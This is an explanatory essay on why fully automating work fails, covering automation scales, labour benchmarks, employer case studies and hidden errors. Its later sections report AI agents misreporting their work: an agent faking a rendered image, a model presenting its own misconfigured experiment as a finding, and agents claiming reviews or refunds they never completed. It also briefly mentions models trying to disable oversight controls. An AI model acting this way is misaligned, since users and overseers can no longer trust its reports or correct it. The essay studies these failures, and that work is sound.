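# Why full automation of work fails: missing context, amplified bias, unfamiliar conditions and unclear responsibility

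## What full automation is and what the argument against it claims

Work is fully automated when the outputs of a machine or software take effect without a person checking each one first. For example, a bank's software might reject a loan application and send the letter, or a shop's software might pay refunds overnight. If a person must approve the outputs, or can correct them, before they take effect, the arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Many writers now argue that employers and public bodies should keep a human in the loop wherever they use artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems make errors that nobody notices.

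Automation is much older than AI. In 2003, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defined it for its engineers, in *Automation*, as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Josh Kroll's Brookings essay *Why AI is just automation* similarly defines it as moving a task from a person to technology. Both definitions concern a function or task, which is smaller than a job.

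A refund clerk in a shop reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the shop's policy, decides, releases the money and writes a reply. The clerk may also notice that ten broken kettles this week came from one pallet and phone the warehouse, though no procedure requires it. Software that makes the refund decision automates one task, but whether it can replace the clerk depends on everything else the clerk does. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue that studies mostly measure what AI can automate today and how many people have adopted it, and that researchers should examine whole workflows instead. Automating one task can also change the jobs around it. Kroll notes that when banks replaced the loan officer's judgement with a credit score and a cutoff, authority over the decision passed from bankers who knew their clients to an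 underwriting department that saw only the file.

### Levels of automation

Many arrangements fall between a clerk working alone and software working alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and ranked these arrangements on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only in cases its program selects at level 9. At level 10 it acts without taking any account of the person.

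Suppose a customer wants £40 back for a kettle that arrived cracked. At level 5, the software finds the order and proposes a refund, which it pays when a clerk clicks "approve". At level 6, it pays the refund at noon unless a clerk stops it. A human is still formally in the loop, but with 600 payments in the queue and one clerk on duty, most will go out unread. At level 7, the software pays at once and lists the payment in a daily report. A clerk may spot a mistake the next morning, after the money has gone. Full automation in the sense defined above starts at level 7, though a badly staffed level 6 comes close to it.

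A single number can't fully describe how automated a system is, because the same system can be highly automated in one respect and barely in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets the level of automation differ at each. The refund software might collect order records with no human help and leave the choice of action entirely to the clerk.

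These scales remain in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of AI agents, traces its levels to Sheridan and Verplank. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without instructions for each step. The framework takes its five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only in specified risky situations, for example when a refund above £200 goes to a manager, while an observer can only watch.

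Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action, while a weak one can run unsupervised on simple, well-defined tasks. In their view, developers decide how far to automate, however capable the model is.

### How a learned system gets its behaviour

Older office software follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as "refund if the claim arrives within 30 days". A learned system gets its rule from examples. The developers might, for example, collect 50,000 past refund requests and the clerk's decision on each, and start with a formula that has many adjustable numbers. A training program runs the requests through the formula, compares each result with the clerk's decision and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the mismatch. After many passes, the developers stop adjusting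 the numbers and use the formula to decide requests that no clerk has seen. Large language models, the text-producing systems inside most current AI agents, learn in a similar way by predicting the next word throughout an enormous body of text. Developers commonly train them further on people's judgements of their replies.

Kroll insists that such training still produces a rule, though nobody wrote it and it may be too complicated for anyone to read. One consequence, in his loan example, is that an applicant who resembles no earlier successful borrower gets a poor score or none, whatever their actual prospects.

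An error rate is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of outputs checked against the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome. If an auditor rechecks 1,000 refund decisions and finds 30 wrong, the error rate is 3%, and a shop with 200,000 refund requests a year should expect about 6,000 wrong decisions. The rate is an average over the sample, and it counts a wrongly refused £5 the same as a wrongly refused £5,000. Nobody can compute it without knowing the right answers.

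Small error rates add up when an agent works through many steps. If each of *n* steps fails independently with probability *e*, and no mistake is repaired, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At 1% per step, a fifty-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. Agents that test their work and rerun failed steps do better than the formula suggests.

### The argument and its premises

Opponents of full automation name four causes of harm: missing facts, learned bias, unfamiliar conditions and unclear responsibility. The first three lead a system to make mistakes, and the fourth affects what happens afterwards.

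1. AI systems err for reasons that one can describe in advance. They lack facts that bear on the decision, they repeat and strengthen bias in their data, and they meet cases unlike those in their training.
2. These errors are hard to see.
3. When an error does harm, no one clearly answers for it.
4. A person who approves the outputs, or can correct them, would catch enough of the errors or would answer for the result.
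5. Therefore people should stay involved, and work should not pass entirely to AI systems.

Writers often leave the fourth step unstated, yet the conclusion does not follow without it.

One of Kroll's cases illustrates most of the argument, and also its weak point. Stanford's hospital system used a points formula to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccine. The formula gave heavy weight to the risk of dying once infected and little to the risk of catching the disease, so senior staff working from home came ahead of young doctors on the wards. Of 1,300 residents (doctors in training), five got a place in the first group. Kroll objects that blaming the formula "launders responsibility" that belongs to whoever wrote or accepted it. But when people reviewed the list after someone raised the problem, they added only two residents. The formula was also a hand-written rule with no machine learning, which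 suggests that the argument applies to rigid decision rules in general, including AI.

Aviation engineers reached a similar conclusion decades ago. The FAA standard forbids designs that remove the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. The standard could take for granted that a responsible person existed, but critics of AI in offices and public agencies doubt that one exists in those settings.

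Much disagreement about whether full automation "fails" arises because the word has three meanings. The first is that the work is not good enough, as when refund letters are so wrong or incomplete that a customer or manager would reject them. Researchers measure this with automation rates, the share of whole projects that a system finishes to a professional's standard. The second is that the work is good on average but contains errors that no one is looking for, perhaps concentrated on one group of customers. The third is that the work is good but nobody is responsible for it, so the rare customer whom the software wrongly refuses can't find anyone with the power to fix the mistake. A better model solves the first problem. It may make the hidden errors rarer, but also harder to find because people trust it more. It does not make anyone responsible for correcting a wrong refusal.

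### The 2025 papers against full autonomy

Two position papers from 2025 defend the strong form of the view, that nobody should build fully autonomous AI. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents on five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths that developers wrote, then chooses tools and their inputs, then controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which Mitchell and colleagues call fully autonomous, the agent can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They object to this level because such code could override human control.

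For evidence, they gathered statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, drew up fourteen values, and judged how risk changes for each as people hand over control. They conclude that risk rises with autonomy for privacy, safety and security, while benefits and risks grow together for efficiency and assistance to users. They did not measure how often harm occurs at any level of autonomy, so the claim that risk rises is a reasoned and plausible judgement. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

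Their recommendations are more moderate than their title. They want developers and users to adopt clear levels of autonomy, engineers and policymakers to build reliable ways to override agents and set firm limits on what agents may do, and researchers to find ways to verify that agents stay within those limits. They accept semi-autonomous systems.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently. It borrows a three-level scale on which a system first pursues objectives people set, then adapts to a changing environment, and finally develops its own objectives. Full autonomy is the third level without responsible human oversight. The paper gives twelve arguments against it, of varying strength, including threats to human survival, bias, security holes, blind trust and job losses. It cites experiments in which advanced models tried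 to disable oversight controls. These are directly relevant, although the experimenters had strongly nudged the models towards a goal. It also cites a count of AI incidents in the press that stayed below 100 for about seven years and then, from February 2023, climbed past 600. Use of AI and press interest in it grew over the same months, so the count cannot show that any given system became more dangerous. The argument from job losses does not depend on AI making errors. Adewumi and colleagues would keep people in oversight roles even where full automation is possible and profitable, because they consider it humane.

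Adewumi and colleagues leave developers and other stakeholders to design oversight for each use, rather than prescribing a single form. They also ask researchers for real-time monitoring that detects when systems depart from their intended objectives.

Neither definition covers the £40 refund. Software that pays it unchecked is fully automated, but it writes no code and sets no objectives, so a reader could accept both papers and still let it run. Whether any system meets the stricter definitions is open to dispute. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But for full autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels requires only that the model create and execute new code, with no mention of constraints, and coding agents do that routinely.

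Other writers claim less. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should prioritize systems that work with people over autonomous ones, which still have trouble with reliability, transparency and understanding what people need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom co-wrote the first position paper, argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the skills a supervisor needs, an effect Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. This complicates the first paper's remedy and makes the fourth step of the argument harder to defend.

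### The case for full automation

Defenders of full automation argue that the people it would replace also make mistakes. Clerks misread messages, tire, and disagree with one another, so the software's errors should be compared with theirs. If the software errs less often, insisting on human decisions means accepting more wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues report a version of this view, that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. They also grant that AI agents do not vary with hunger, mood or sleep, but point out that language models are inconsistent in other ways. Adewumi and colleagues report the related complaint that people are a bottleneck, and that removing them would speed up progress that benefits everyone.

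Kroll is no enthusiast for automation, but he provides some of the best arguments for it. A banker who can make exceptions can approve a promising applicant whom the formula would reject, but Kroll writes that in practice such discretion often favours the well-connected. An automated decision can also leave a complete record of the inputs, the rule and the result, while a banker's reasons may be impossible to recover.

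Defenders add that the systems are improving quickly. An error rate describes one version of one system, and a requirement for human approval that made sense for last year's version may only add delay and cost to the next. Adewumi and colleagues refuse to put a time limit on their position because some of their arguments do not depend on the state of the technology. That is fair for responsibility and for the value of work to the people who do it, but much weaker for accuracy, where the evidence can change with each release.

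Comparing automated work with people's work is the right test of whether it is good enough. The comparison needs more care where errors are hidden, because a system and a group of people with the same error rate can do different damage. Ten clerks tend to make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. One faulty rule repeats the same mistake for every similar customer, and Kroll warns that such failures spread quickly and can harm many more people. But a shop that finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once, which is harder to do with ten clerks.

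In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) would have AI work alone, assist a person, or act as an adversary that challenges the person's judgement, depending on each task's risk and complexity. They also note that people and AI working together often perform worse than expected, so on their view adding a person to the process needs as much justification as removing one.

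## How much work AI systems complete without human help

One way to test whether automated work is good enough is to give an AI agent a whole job that a client once paid a person to do, let it finish without help, and judge whether the client would have accepted the result. The best-known test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, launched it in October 2025.

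### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted to use work that people had paid for. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere online. They had 240 projects left after removing those that were incomplete or unsuitable for testing.

Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished work the professional produced. In one project, the task is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover the client supplies. In another, it is to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours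 or cost more than $10,000, which pulls the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633.

The agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three evaluators each compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's by this test, so a half-finished project does not count. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy its checklist and still fall below professional standards. People still do the judging because an automated judge overestimated newer models' scores two- to threefold, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

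The evaluators in the launch study agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the AI work was bad, and evaluators who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work becomes more complex. The evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison and were asked to take no more than 20. They could miss a fault that takes an hour to find, such as a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet, which would make the automation rate too high. But they also know which version is the professional's, and that may make them judge the AI's version more harshly.

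### From six projects to thirty-eight

At launch, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The other five agents scored between 0.8% and 2.1%. The projects Manus completed were cheaper than average. Professionals had charged $1,720 for them, about 1.2% of the $143,991 charged for the whole set.

Many of the failures were crude. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%, with some deliverables counted in more than one category. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* describes a jewellery project in which the agent had to change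 the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and generated two new rings that did not match each other.

The agents succeeded at some work that people charge for. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos, wrote reports and programmed interactive charts. Scale AI concluded that the launch results did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation.

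Newer models scored higher within a few months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of the projects acceptably. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The first published figure for Fable 5, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, was 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, so the correction changes little. An unconfirmed figure for November 2026 puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. If it is right, the best agent went from six acceptable projects to 99 in about a year.

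Better models explain only part of the rise, because the agents also had better equipment. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor where the job needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Equipment can matter a good deal. At launch, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it used a screen and mouse, though that is a difference of only two projects. Still, the three July models worked under broadly similar arrangements and scored between 6.3% and 15.8%, which suggests that the model matters too. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50. Fable 5 costs more to run, and the Center wanted most projects to finish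 within the budget.

The sample is also small. If the 240 projects were a random selection of such work, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 21%, which is still well above 2.5%.

A firm thinking of using Fable 5 in this way would need to consider the other 202 projects. If it sent every finished project straight to the client, about five clients in six would receive work they could reasonably reject. Checking the work first would mean paying someone to do it. Failed attempts also cost money, so an agent's price per attempt can be a poor guide to its price per usable result. If every attempt had used its full $150 limit, the computing bill would have been about $950 for each acceptable project, more than the $633 that a professional charged on average. The real bill was lower because most attempts stayed under the limit, and computing costs may fall.

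The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate did not fall as the time a professional needed for a project rose. A firm therefore can't predict failures from a project's length and give the short ones to an agent and the long ones to people. Current models can finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game that runs in real time.

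### What the index leaves out

The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring) and work in a team (such as project management). They also excluded jobs whose effects take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking, and jobs that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as programming the server side of a website. These criteria would also exclude the work of the refund clerk from the previous section, because the clerk deals with customers.

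The index leaves out server programming, which current models often do well, so its scores may be lower than they would otherwise be. It also leaves out conversation and teamwork, which probably raises the scores. Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an agent with a perfect score could do worse than people on the kinds of work the index omits.

The index also rules out missing facts, one of the four causes of harm that critics of full automation describe. The freelancer who did each project supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers checked that these were sufficient. Clients rarely supply such complete information. A client may forget to mention that the bathroom door opens inwards, and a good designer will call and ask. AI systems tested on the index cannot ask questions, but the projects are designed so that none are needed.

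The evaluation company Artificial Analysis built the AA-Briefcase test from projects that would take weeks, and scattered the relevant facts over thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria of any model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

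This gap is expected because small error rates compound across a report's requirements, just as they do across an agent's steps. An agent that meets each of twenty independent requirements 95% of the time will meet all twenty only about 36% of the time. A client who needs all twenty will send back most of the reports. Another client might accept correcting one mistake and still save a day's work, but then a person has checked the report and the work is no longer fully automated.

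Outsiders have limited ways to check the Remote Labor Index. Its makers publish ten projects and keep the other 230 private so that developers cannot train models on them. This precaution is sensible, but it means readers must largely trust the two organisations that run the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviews AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), rates the index "Not enough info" in its review, *Remote Labor Index*.

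### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch has also tried to automate its own work. As the employer, it knows what the work is for and what it would accept from a new colleague, whereas people evaluating a stranger's floor plan can only estimate both.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tested AI systems on parts of his own job in February 2026. He counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result in practice, and the systems failed every task. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about the results. The article looked acceptable, but its style and some of its facts were wrong in so many places that he would rather have started again. He also asked ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter.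 It moved only some of the text and handled the footnotes badly.

Moving footnotes is not a researcher's main intellectual work, but an article can't be published until someone has done it. Most benchmarks leave out this kind of work. They give the model a self-contained question with all the information it needs, and they end when it answers. By the time the Remote Labor Index appeared, models had come close to human experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web research. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that AI could help people a great deal with their work, but not as a measure of whether it could finish a project alone. A person doing a whole job has to find out what the task is, gather the material, notice when something has gone wrong and put the result into a form that others can use.

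*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three more reasons why AI systems do better on benchmarks than in practice. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to show progress over earlier models, without asking how well a person would do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark.

Hong and colleagues therefore extended Ho's experiment to more of the institute's work. This round, which Epoch published in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, including graphic design and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each result against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

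Hong and colleagues caution that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as programming and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. For instance, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

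GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake while running a small experiment on other AI models. It set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who didn't check the set-up could easily have believed it.

In November 2026, Epoch published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six newer models, including the two in its title, on real Epoch tasks. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

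OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra that same month with much more favourable figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five of its attempts. This is a demanding standard, and the result is good for an AI test. But the model still got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five tries, a failure rate that an office running the same analysis every week would notice.

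Epoch's results come from a single research institute judging its own work on only 11 tasks, and they are subject to a selection effect. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the institute now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will tend to show models failing at the rest. The finding that no model met the standard is therefore compatible with steady progress in automating small tasks at the institute.

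### What happened when employers tried it

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after putting an AI voice bot on its phone lines. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

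The bank admitted it was wrong to think it no longer needed the 45 people. Critics of automation often cite this case, but it doesn't show that the bot gave customers wrong answers. A bot can handle thousands of simple calls correctly and still leave plenty of work for the staff, because the difficult calls take longer or the total number of calls goes up.

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which it compared to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again for the customers whom the software served badly, so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the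 assistant, although news reports of a "reversal" can give the impression that it abandoned automation. Later in 2025, it put the assistant's work at the equivalent of more than 800 agents.

IBM also kept its automation. It says its internal assistant, AskHR, handles 94% of employees' routine human resources questions, and people deal with the rest. In May 2025, chief executive Arvind Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff. He added that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople.

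The 94% is impressive, but it comes from a company that sells such software, and it covers only routine questions. It also doesn't measure accuracy. If an employee asks how much parental leave she can take and believes the wrong figure she is given, she has no reason to contact the department, so her question looks like a success.

The experience of a few famous companies doesn't show how often employers reverse job cuts they made because of AI, and surveys on this need careful reading. Robert Half, a staffing firm, has asked hiring managers about rehiring for roles that their companies had cut because of AI. The firm earns money when companies hire, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Hiring managers are also better placed to report that a role was refilled than to explain why. A company might rehire because the software did poor work, but it might also rehire because business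 grew or because it had cut too many people, and neither of those reasons would count against the software.

### What kind of failure these results measure

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the simplest kind of failure, in which the work is not good enough. This happened on most whole projects in the Remote Labor Index and on the tasks that remain in Epoch's test. IBM's experience and Epoch's chart-making suggest that AI systems do better on narrower, more repetitive tasks, which employers are also likely to automate first.

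We can learn much less from the results about errors that nobody is looking for. An evaluator who rejects a floor plan has noticed something wrong with it, but nobody measured how many faults remained in the 38 projects that passed. As models improve, more of their mistakes may resemble Astra's misread experiment and fewer may resemble the eight-second video. Neither the index nor Epoch's tests were designed to address who is responsible for a bad result. Klarna's promise that a customer can always reach a person comes closer to addressing this, provided that the person has the power to fix the problem.

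Any statement about what AI systems can't yet do also needs a date, because the best confirmed score on the index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. It can't keep multiplying at that rate, since another sixfold rise would take it to 100%, and the remaining projects may be harder. In February 2026, Ho forecast a 5% chance that an AI could write his data article to a usable standard by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. For moving the article to the website, including footnotes, he gave a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028.

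## How automated errors go unnoticed

A shop that pays refunds by software will make some mistakes, and the harm depends largely on how many of them someone catches in time. The number that escape is:

unnoticed errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of a system's errors that some check catches before they do harm. Suppose a system decides 100,000 requests a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Staff review a random 5% of the decisions before they take effect and catch 80% of the wrong ones they see. Of the 1,000 wrong decisions, about 50 fall into the sample, and the reviewers catch about 40 of those. The detection rate is about 4%, and about 960 wrong decisions reach customers.

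Doubling the review sample to 10% still leaves 920 errors undetected, while halving the error rate reduces that to 480. Staff would have to read 65,000 decisions to get the same result by review alone. The assumption that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in their sample may be optimistic, because their attention lapses when nearly every case is correct.

Sampling measures errors much better than it removes them. The reviewers in the example found 40 errors in 5,000 decisions, or 0.8%, and a manager who knew they miss one error in five could correct the estimate to 1%. But a small sample gives weak assurance, even when reviewers find no errors in it. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen decisions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 therefore rules out only error rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

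As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean checks the true error rate could be as high as 3/*n*. A shop that wants to show a rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 clean checks. The rule assumes that reviewers spot every error in the work they check. If they spot only 80%, the true rate after 300 clean checks could be as high as about 1.25%, instead of 1%. Even when the average rate is low, the rate for one group of customers can be high.

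### Wrong answers that look right

When a hurried clerk makes a mistake, the letter often shows other signs of hurry, such as a misspelt name or a missing order number. A language model writes wrong refusals as cleanly as correct ones, so the reader loses that warning. Mitchell and colleagues, in their paper on human oversight, cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also cite evidence that experienced programmers assume an agent's code is correct if it passes its tests.

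Pictures can also mislead. In the bathroom project from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned room. The Center for AI Safety found that the agent had faked the picture with an image generator, and that the actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A client who looked at the picture without opening the 3D file would have had no reason to reject the work.

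### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Some errors become obvious with time, but often too late for the discovery to be of much use. A five-year loan may go bad in its third year, after the bank has replaced the software that approved it. Complaints arrive sooner but reveal some kinds of error more than others. Customers may complain if the software wrongly refuses them £40, though many will give up or assume the refusal was correct, and those who receive the £40 twice have little reason to report it.

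In other cases, no one ever observes the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision made in a case determines whether anyone observes its outcome.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and approves 6,000, of which 300 end in default. The bank can see from its records that 5% of its approvals were mistakes. Now suppose that 2,800 of the 4,000 applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank then made 3,100 wrong decisions, or 31% of the total, but has evidence of only 300. Its records would be the same if only 400 of the refused applicants would have repaid.

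The missing outcomes also distort tests of new software. If the bank tests a new model on its past borrowers, the test includes only people the old system approved, although the new model will have to judge everyone who applies. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that such tests systematically misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for the full population of applicants. Bail decisions have the same problem, because a court can't observe whether a defendant it keeps in jail would have come back for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing.

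Lenders try to fill the gap with "reject inference", which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved, for instance from the records of similar people who got loans. The method Coston and colleagues propose works only if the recorded facts about applicants account for any link between the bank's decisions and repayment. If loan officers refused people for reasons that never entered the file, such as a worrying conversation, the refused applicants may differ from approved ones who look the same on paper, which would make the estimates wrong. A bank can get better evidence by lending to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, though this leads to some extra defaults.

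Selective labels also arise when humans make the decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, presents them as the core difficulty in judging a new system on data from the human decisions it is meant to improve. But human loan officers differ in how strict they are. An applicant whom one officer would refuse may reach a more lenient colleague and repay the loan, which gives some evidence of the strict officer's mistakes. An automated system that applies a single cutoff to everyone removes that comparison.

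### Agents that report work they did not do

An AI agent usually ends a task with a report of what it did, and a busy user may read nothing else. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested how reliable these reports are in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. Every set was small enough for each model to take in all at once. The researchers checked the log of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared there.

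The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. It disclosed that the review was incomplete in only about one in five of these runs.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, so they could also measure how many were missed when models falsely reported a complete review. Models missed 58% of the defects in those runs, compared with 32% in runs where they had opened every file. They missed even more, 77%, when they admitted that their review was incomplete, but their users at least knew to look further. More capable models that left a review incomplete were no more likely to admit it than weaker ones.

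These rates don't apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. But similar evidence comes from ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Some of the mistakes were small, such as a wrong count of the items on a to-do list. Others meant the job was unfinished. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place.

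Customer service is a closer parallel to the refund shop. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. A program compared the final state of the company's database with what it should have been. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that it had changed a booking and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either. Such false claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail. That is about one in ten of all conversations, including the successful ones.

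In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of their failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, though Advani warns that this is only one set of tasks and may differ from the others in other ways.

The problem also appears in physical work. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, reports false claims of success in 15% to 34% of failed attempts, depending on the model and software. False reports may also mostly overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build or improve other agents, nine of the final reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. Based on this small sample, a manager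 would need to check only the reports that claimed success.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be partly to blame. If the people or programs that grade an agent can't tell finished work from a convincing account of it, they will reward both. Their experiment did not test this explanation, but OpenAI has blamed a similar grading fault for false claims by its earlier model o3. The company says it reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. In Smyth and colleagues' test, the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

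### Why a second AI can be a weak check

A shop could have a second AI system check every decision, raising the share reviewed from 5% to 100%. This helps only if the second system catches the first one's errors.

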